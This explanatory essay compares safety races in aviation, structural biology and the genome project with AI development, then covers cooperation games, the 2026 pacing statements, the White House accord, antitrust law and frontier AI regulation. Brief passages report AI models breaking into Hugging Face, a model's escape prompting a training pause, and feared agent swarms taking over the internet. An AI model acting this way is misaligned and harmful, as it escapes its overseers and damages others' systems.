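About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, according to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. But flying is now extremely safe. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. That figure excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* gives a worldwide estimate from 2022, which implies that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

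Congress let American airlines set their own fares and routes from 1978, and their accident rate kept falling even as they competed on price.

A crash in December 1974 shows what rivals can gain by sharing information. A TWA jet descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots had less reason to fear losing their licences if they admitted a mistake.

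Today, anyone who works in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. According to the University of North Dakota, safety scientists pool these reports with other data to look for warning signs before an accident happens.

United would have lost nothing by telling TWA about the mountain. Passengers don't choose an airline because it knows about a hazard its rivals have missed, and a crash at one airline can frighten customers away from all of them. An AI developer may have more to lose by sharing, because a detailed account of how its model failed could reveal what the model can do or how the developer trained it.

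Common standards also remove the temptation to save money by cutting safety training. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) gives the example of crew resource management, training that helps crews communicate and encourages junior members to question a captain's decisions. Flight crews worldwide must take it at various stages of their careers, so an airline can't undercut its rivals by dropping it. Aircraft makers accept shared standards partly because they want to sell the same plane in many countries.

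Accident investigation also works similarly in different countries. Under an international convention, its purpose is to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and many countries give the job to an agency separate from the aviation regulator. When investigators find a fault, every airline with the same kind of plane can learn about it. A manufacturer might prefer to keep a fault secret, but it also needs to know about faults in parts it buys from the same suppliers as its rivals.

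In a 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt asked whether this caution would survive the arrival of AI in aviation. He found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of slow improvement. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Gupta, 2020), a summary of the report, describes a measured approach that starts with less critical uses. For example, a company can gain experience with software that plans maintenance before it lets similar software fly a plane.

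The industry's institutions depend on information, and they didn't stop the MAX from entering service because Boeing kept much of what it knew about MCAS to itself. They worked better only after the second crash. Within three days, China, the European Union and Canada had grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed. The FAA had become too close to Boeing, but that mattered less because foreign regulators could act without it.

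### Racing to solve protein structures

Scientists compete for credit, most of which goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this competition affects the quality of research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model of the protein's shape to fit the data. They deposit their models in a public database, the Protein Data Bank.

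The database records several objective measures of a structure's quality. Hill and Stein combined three: how fine a detail the data show, how well the model fits data held back from the modelling, and how many parts of the model have implausible angles. They measured speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure. They could also see when two teams had been working on the same protein at once, because the team that lost the race usually deposited its structure too.

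Scientists don't know for certain whether they have a rival, so Hill and Stein mainly compared proteins by how much attention their structures were likely to attract. They predicted each structure's citations from what scientists already knew about the protein, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the protein's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th.

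Among ordinary laboratories, the high-potential structures, those of the proteins scientists most wanted to understand, were about 60% more likely to be in a race, though the chance was still only about 10%. Scientists finished them two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

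The effect shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the structure, which strongly predicts its quality. This suggests the effect isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. High-potential projects also produced lower-quality structures than low-potential projects by the same lead scientist, so the result isn't just due to careless people choosing popular topics.

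Their best evidence that competition is the cause comes from government-funded consortia that set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to race to be first. The consortia spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists worked faster on them. The quality of the consortia's structures still fell as potential rose, but less steeply than at other laboratories. The difference between the two groups implies that competition made scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and lowered their quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

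Journals' choices could also produce this pattern without anyone rushing. A journal may accept a rough model of an exciting protein but reject an equally rough model of a dull one, and an ordinary laboratory might then never deposit the rejected model. The consortia deposited structures whether or not a journal would publish them. But this selection would also make ordinary laboratories' deposited models of dull proteins better than the consortia's, and Hill and Stein found that they were about equally good.

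A survey experiment also suggests that people rush when they have rivals. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The biologists expected to submit a paper after 11 months if they were told that a rival was very likely, and after 17 months if they were told that a rival was unlikely. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip a check, or they may mostly save time in other ways. Hill and Stein found broadly similar responses in other sciences, but fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey.

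Losing one of these races is less disastrous than formal models of AI development usually assume. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations. Hill and Stein (2025) also found in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that scientists expect losing to hurt them more than it does. Overestimating the harm of losing could make people hurry more than the real prize justifies.

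Rushed work in structural biology is expensive to improve because other scientists usually have to grow a new crystal and start again. Later work closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attributed to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. At about $120,000 for each repeated structure, Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the cost per structure varies too. These figures are rough, and the higher ones count repeats that didn't improve quality. Some scientists would also have repeated the work without a race, for instance because they had better equipment.

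One remedy Hill and Stein suggest is to end the race earlier. Once a team had successfully started on a protein, other teams would have to leave it alone, so the first team could take the time to do the job well. But this would also protect a team that turned out to be slow or incompetent.

### The race for the human genome

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it within three years for much less money. The public project responded by moving its target date up to 2003 and aiming to produce a rough draft first. In June 2000, the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. The public project finished in April 2003, about two years ahead of its original schedule.

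Celera almost certainly made the draft human genome arrive sooner, since the public project changed its timetable within months of the company's announcement. It is harder to say how much sooner, because both sides were buying faster sequencing machines, which would have sped up the work anyway. Celera also used the data that the public laboratories released daily, so its effort wasn't wholly separate.

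The rush lowered the quality of the public draft, but only for a while. The draft had well over 100,000 gaps, and the project's scientists closed almost all of them over the next few years. Unlike a structural biologist with a poor crystal, they could build on much of their earlier work. They also had the money to finish. Hill and Stein put the project's total cost at $3 billion, which is within their range for the cost of racing in structural biology.

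Celera's business had a longer-lasting downside, because the company sold access to its data and restricted how others could use it. Academics could see the sequences but couldn't pass them on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which had happened for every gene by 2003.

In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams used this timing to measure how the restrictions affected later research. She compared genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with genes that were already public. Celera's rights reduced later scientific research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20% to 30%. The gap persisted for years after the rights expired, perhaps because scientists had built up knowledge of the public genes and preferred to keep working on them.

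Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. She found that research on them increased once they became public, which is hard to explain by how interesting they were. The finding concerns Celera's particular contracts, though, not intellectual property in general. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later found that, on average, patents on human genes had little effect on follow-on research.

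Williams compared restricted genes with public ones, not outcomes with and without the race, so the estimate also does not show that science would have been better off without Celera. If Celera made the whole genome available a year or two earlier, that benefit could outweigh a loss on the minority of genes it briefly controlled.

### When rivalry lowers quality

Airlines have a strong reason to prevent crashes, because a crash is impossible to hide and the victims are customers whose families can sue. Anyone can also look up the quality of a protein structure in the database, but quality still fell under competition. The scientist who rushed got the credit, and another laboratory repeated the work at its own expense. Publishing a measure of quality may do little unless a poor result harms the person responsible for it.

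Repeated use also helps, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Even a rare fault tends to show up, and a near miss on one flight can make all later ones safer. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. A flight the day before the crash had revealed the danger without killing anyone, but that crew's solution never reached the pilots of the flight that crashed.

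A common regulator can prevent a company from gaining an advantage by lowering its standards, but only if it finds out what the company is doing. The FAA relied too much on Boeing for that information. No regulator oversaw the quality of protein structures or Celera's contracts, but a publicly funded rival in the genome race ended the restrictions in those contracts by giving its results away.

Airlines have all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from their record which one matters most. AI developers have some of them for everyday errors. A coding agent that keeps deleting files will affect thousands of paying customers, who can complain or switch to a competitor. Developers have fewer of these advantages when the harm falls on people who aren't their customers, as with AI-written scams. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no earlier accidents to investigate, and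 frontier developers in different countries have no common regulator that could suspend the use of their models.

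## Agreements among rival companies

Companies without a common regulator can try to restrain each other by agreement, and in 2026 several AI developers said they wanted to. The leaders of four of them publicly backed a slower pace on the same day in September, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House later that month. Neither the leaders' statements nor the accord limited how fast anyone develops AI.

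### When cooperation is worth the risk

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified what makes a company more likely to develop AI carefully, expecting its rivals to do the same. In their analysis, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it falls below that level. Cooperating companies can still compete over everything else.

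Suppose a company gets a if it and its rival both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it puts the chance of its rival cooperating at p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this, each of which favours cooperation:

- High trust: the company thinks its rival will probably cooperate (p is high).
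- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate (a is high).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone loses little (b is not too low).
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone gains little (c is low).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both defect (d is low).

In the earlier game between two developers, being careful together was worth 4 and going fast alone was worth 5, so a developer would go fast even if it trusted its rival completely. If going fast alone were worth only 3, a developer should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. The table shows how changing any one payoff by half a point affects this 50% threshold.

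| Change in one payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Being careful together is worth 4.5 instead of 4 | 40% |
| Being careful alone costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |
| Going fast alone is worth 2.5 instead of 3 | 40% |
| Going fast together costs 0.5 instead of nothing | 33% |

Rivals that don't much trust each other can still cooperate if cheating would be bad enough for the cheater. Trust also leads to more trust, and distrust to more distrust. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up to each other gradually, so that no company gains much by cheating at any one step.

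"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends four strategies for helping rival companies cooperate. Companies and others can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Rivals can work together on shared research problems, for instance by building datasets for safety research. Companies can let outsiders see more of how they develop AI. Governments, customers and the industry itself can reward high safety standards or punish low ones. One possible reward is early access to the newest computing hardware.

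### What an agreement needs

To restrain a company tempted to break it, an agreement must define what counts as a breach, make breaches detectable and penalize them. Askell and colleagues warn that when terms are unclear, companies can't tell whether a rival has broken them and so can't respond. They quote a promise OpenAI made in 2018 to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

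A clear request isn't enough to make rival companies pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). None could be confident that the others would follow, and the letter gave them no way to check.

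Two older industries show why penalties for breaking an agreement matter. American chemical companies ran a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. They suggest this may be because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

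Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed an agreement for AI that comes closer to the standard. As Felstead describes it, evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once defined safety thresholds were met. Anthropic has likewise acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

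### From a petition to a promise

Pressure for an agreement came partly from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people's ability to control it. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

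The petition's signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and explained that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. The petition binds nobody, but it lets researchers at every company see that their counterparts share the worry, and Askell and colleagues argue that such common knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, and added that he would like the laboratories to start designing mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

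On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

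1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
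3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify.

The only commitment that binds any company is Anthropic's promise to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals do. The promise is fairly clear about what it requires, and outsiders could see if Anthropic removed the evaluators. But it sets no penalty and doesn't limit speed. Its main use would be to make a later agreement on speed verifiable.

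Amodei dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He writes that today's models are a "gold mine of insight" and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also says that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. In Gan's model of pauses between countries, a leader six months ahead could stop completely for 12 months before the follower caught up. On those assumptions, companies in democratic countries could gain at most a year, the low end of what Amodei wants, unless China slowed down too.

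Amodei's rivals answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

These replies meet none of the three requirements, since nobody named a rate of progress, a date or a consequence for going faster. They may still have increased trust a little, particularly since Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. OpenAI did pause some training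 eight days later, but it was responding to a model's escape rather than keeping an agreement.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of controls:

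- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
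- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

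The accord is clearer than the September replies about what companies should do, since anyone could check whether a company has hired an auditor. It is much vaguer about how good the controls must be. The auditors report to the audited company's board, and Gan notes that nothing requires the company to publish the results. A rival therefore can't see whether the controls work, which it would need to know before relying on them. The accord also sets no penalties. Nvidia could in principle reward careful developers with early access to its newest chips, the kind of incentive Askell and colleagues suggest, but signing the accord doesn't commit it to do so.

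Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could supply what the accord lacks, but only if it could inspect companies and penalise them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, but the accord does not mention the speed of development.

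### What audits do to a race

Gan applied the model of three racing developers to the accord and concluded that the accord would not slow them. Each developer can still choose how much computing it uses for capability research, and each gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety work.

Gan modeled what happens when every developer must devote more of its computing to safety. In the baseline, each devotes 5% to safety and 50% to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With 10% for safety, the developers raise capability research to 59% and the risk falls to 67.5%. With 25% for safety, they raise it to 75% and the risk falls to 53.6%. They do more capability research because better safety knowledge makes racing less dangerous, while the prize for winning stays the same. Gan's formulas imply that the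 risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept capability research at 50%, so the increase cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. With the same 25% for safety, a common rule on capability research would cut the risk to 4.1%.

That response is probably too strong. A developer that spends 25% of its computing on safety and 75% on research has none left for customers. Gan's developers can do this because the model leaves out what they earn from customers during development, but companies with bills like Anthropic's could not. The true effect of so much extra safety work might therefore lie between the two figures. The accord, however, does not require a company to spend five times as much on safety.

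Gan also set safety back to 5% and compared a limit on one developer's capability research with the same limit on all three. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% with no limit.

| Limit on capability research | One developer alone | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing | 68% | 52% |
| 5% of computing | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% of computing | 57% | 6% |

At every level Gan tried, a company acting alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the benefit to everyone's safety that a common limit would. Even a company willing to make a moderate sacrifice bears most of the burden of a slowdown for this smaller benefit.

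Gan's model can't show how well audits work, because it doesn't include auditing. It also leaves out the possibility that an audit under the accord slows a company directly, which would happen if an auditor found a serious fault and the board committee delayed a release until engineers fixed it. Each developer in the model chooses one research share and keeps it, so rivals can't punish a company for breaking a pledge. Voluntary restraint sometimes lasts in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals can punish a company that breaks its pledge. The accord would do more to support that restraint if the auditors told rivals what they found.

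### Why lawyers advise against a pause

An agreement specific enough to slow AI development might break antitrust law, which protects competition between companies because it usually benefits the public. A price war is also a collective action problem, as Askell and colleagues point out, since every company in it would earn more if they all stopped, but customers benefit while it continues. Courts therefore distrust rivals who say that competition has gone too far.

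The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering the justification. A pact to stop developing and releasing products looks much like an agreement to limit output.

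The legal risk depends on what rivals do together. A company that slows down alone, even under public pressure, raises little concern because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. Companies are also allowed to ask the government for rules. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting fall under the rule of reason, and Lawfare points to an exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, proposes asking whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. Sharing a method for detecting deception would probably pass that test, while comparing launch dates might not.

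Even cooperation on security can raise antitrust concerns. Through a coalition called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair security flaws. CEI, a free-market think tank, quotes antitrust experts who thought the coalition risked violating the Sherman Act.

The legal risks of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme depend on its form. Felstead considers it more defensible if each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor than if the developers sign one with each other. But even with a shared auditor, one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. The larger difficulty is that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

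Rival companies may not be able to defend an agreement on safety grounds. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't party to any sale. But even if a company might eventually win, its lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

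### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman disagreed that companies needed to wait for one before working on safety, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI doesn't need permission to test its models longer or admit evaluators, and it has twice paused training on its own. Altman is right about that kind of work, but Amodei is right about a joint limit on speed, because each company's restraint would depend on an agreement with the others.

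Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the four companies agreed, mostly on September 12, to slow down, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. They also cite the July petition as an early sign of coordination. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

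To win, the plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed. Four executives endorsed an idea in public without settling any terms, which is weak evidence of a deal. Their statements were so vague that they were nearly useless as restraint, but that vagueness may be the best legal defence. It is also unclear whether subscribers would lose overall from a real slowdown. New capabilities would arrive later, but Gan observes that a limit on research would free computing power to serve customers with existing models.

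The case also shows a weakness in the waiver. If federal officials merely promised not to sue, subscribers and state attorneys general still could. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Congress could also create a safe harbour for safety collaboration.

Guidance from regulators would be easier to get. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group. In July 2026 the Chamber published suggestions for the new version from its panel of antitrust experts, which includes senior enforcers from seven administrations. The experts raised several subjects, including information sharing and the return of safe harbours,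 meaning kinds of collaboration that the agencies would not normally challenge. Felstead reports that several submissions to the agencies sought protection for safety work shared between AI developers, and wants the guidelines to explain when a pause could fall under the rule of reason.

The administration, however, has praised the rivalry that a waiver would reduce. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), White House economic official Ryan Baasch calls it "a blessing" that at least five frontier labs keep overtaking each other on benchmarks.

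### Should the industry police itself?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the whole approach. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that government enforcement, he expects companies to capture the people who monitor them.

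Pay is one thing that could compromise evaluators' independence. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money probably comes from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff, many will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. He also quotes a critic who says that the evaluation group METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

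Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others, and it called for a slower race while it was ahead. Karpf would rather see existing regulators hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

The best reply is that Amodei's essay calls on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, so he isn't offering voluntary evaluators as a replacement for government. Three months earlier, in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had argued for government power to stop dangerous models, and in November he proposed legislation. A rule that helps Anthropic can also be a good one. Evaluators who start now can learn what access they need and which records reveal a problem, and legislators will need that knowledge to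 write a requirement that works.

This reply answers the charge that Amodei wants no outside authority, but doesn't address Karpf's point about independence. Evaluators would be harder to capture if all the developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned them to companies. They would also need the right to publish their findings and protection from removal. Anthropic could grant some of this by contract, but it can't give a voluntary scheme power over a rival that declines to join.

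## Public rules that change the incentives

A government can send evaluators into any developer's offices, while Anthropic can only admit them to its own. Companies that obey a law also don't have to trust each other or risk an antitrust case. In the small game between two developers, any fine above 1 was enough to make both careful. Legislators don't know the real payoffs, though, so they also have to choose which part of a developer's calculation to change.

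### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law makes a company compensate the people it injures, which gives it a reason to consider harm it would otherwise ignore. The law can work even if the company bears only part of that harm. In the same game, a developer would have switched to being careful if it had borne more than 3 of the 10 units of harm it caused.

Drug makers compete fiercely to reach the market first, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to liability, insurance, strict approval rules and customers who prefer proven medicines. AI customers find it much harder to judge whether a model is safe.

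Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. The developer can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. That is less than the $20 billion gain, so it has an incentive to release the model. Compulsory insurance would help only with accidents small enough for insurers to cover.

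The effect of liability on developers also depends on whether victims have to prove fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. Under a fault rule, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, however much damage its model does, so the rule rewards precautions but does little to discourage speed. Courts also consider what other companies do when deciding what is reasonable, so hurried testing may look acceptable if the whole industry does it.

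Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

### Tests that no rival can skip

A developer that spends another month on testing loses a month to any rival that doesn't. If the law requires the same tests of both, neither gains by skipping them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes slowing down for safety as a collective action problem that requires regulation to solve.

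In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed outside tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, but that agency also illustrates a danger of this approach, because it relied on Boeing for information about the 737 MAX.

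A government agency could run the tests, or the government could license private organisations to run them. Private evaluators might find it easier to hire specialists, but they would depend on developers for business. An evaluator that often fails models may lose clients to a more lenient one, so the government would have to check the evaluators' work closely enough to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

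Many existing rules don't require outside testing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that European law relies on the providers of general-purpose models to evaluate their own risks. It cites research showing that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves, and that their routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want. The essay also argues that testing a model by itself misses harms that depend on how people use it. For example, long conversations can make a chatbot's safety training less effective.

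A law requiring tests can also be passed too early. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and incidents, and began asking for binding rules once models had become dangerously good at hacking.

### What the law requires in December 2026

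The laws that now exist mostly require disclosure.

| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 | Main duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Starts January 1, 2027 | Register, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Starts in 2027 | Similar disclosure duties |
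| European Union (AI Act) | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Document models, and for the most capable ones assess and reduce serious risks |
| United States (federal) | No general law on frontier AI | None |

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. Legislators can use that evidence to write better rules. The report finds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a way to address AI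 that automates AI research.

New York's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to register and publish a safety framework, while every frontier developer has to report critical incidents. The state will keep those reports out of its public records. That may encourage companies to be frank, but a rival may never hear about a fault its own models share.

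The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are small. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Fines of that size can't outweigh the value of an early launch, so the law has to work mainly through embarrassment and the threat of tougher rules. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law.

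Europe can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act's timetable, from August 2026 the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but its proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

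*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes AI legislation in Washington as largely stalled. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Their Senate leader's office has called AI a top priority, but President Trump could veto a bill, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects him to.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

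A deception case would make it riskier for companies to exaggerate their safety work, but they could avoid that risk by promising less. If regulators punish broken safety promises but no law requires companies to make any, the careful companies that publish detailed commitments take on the most legal risk.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he thinks a federal law should contain:

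1. Risk assessments. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. A government agency or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block internal training and use as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to admit them, as Anthropic already does.
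4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
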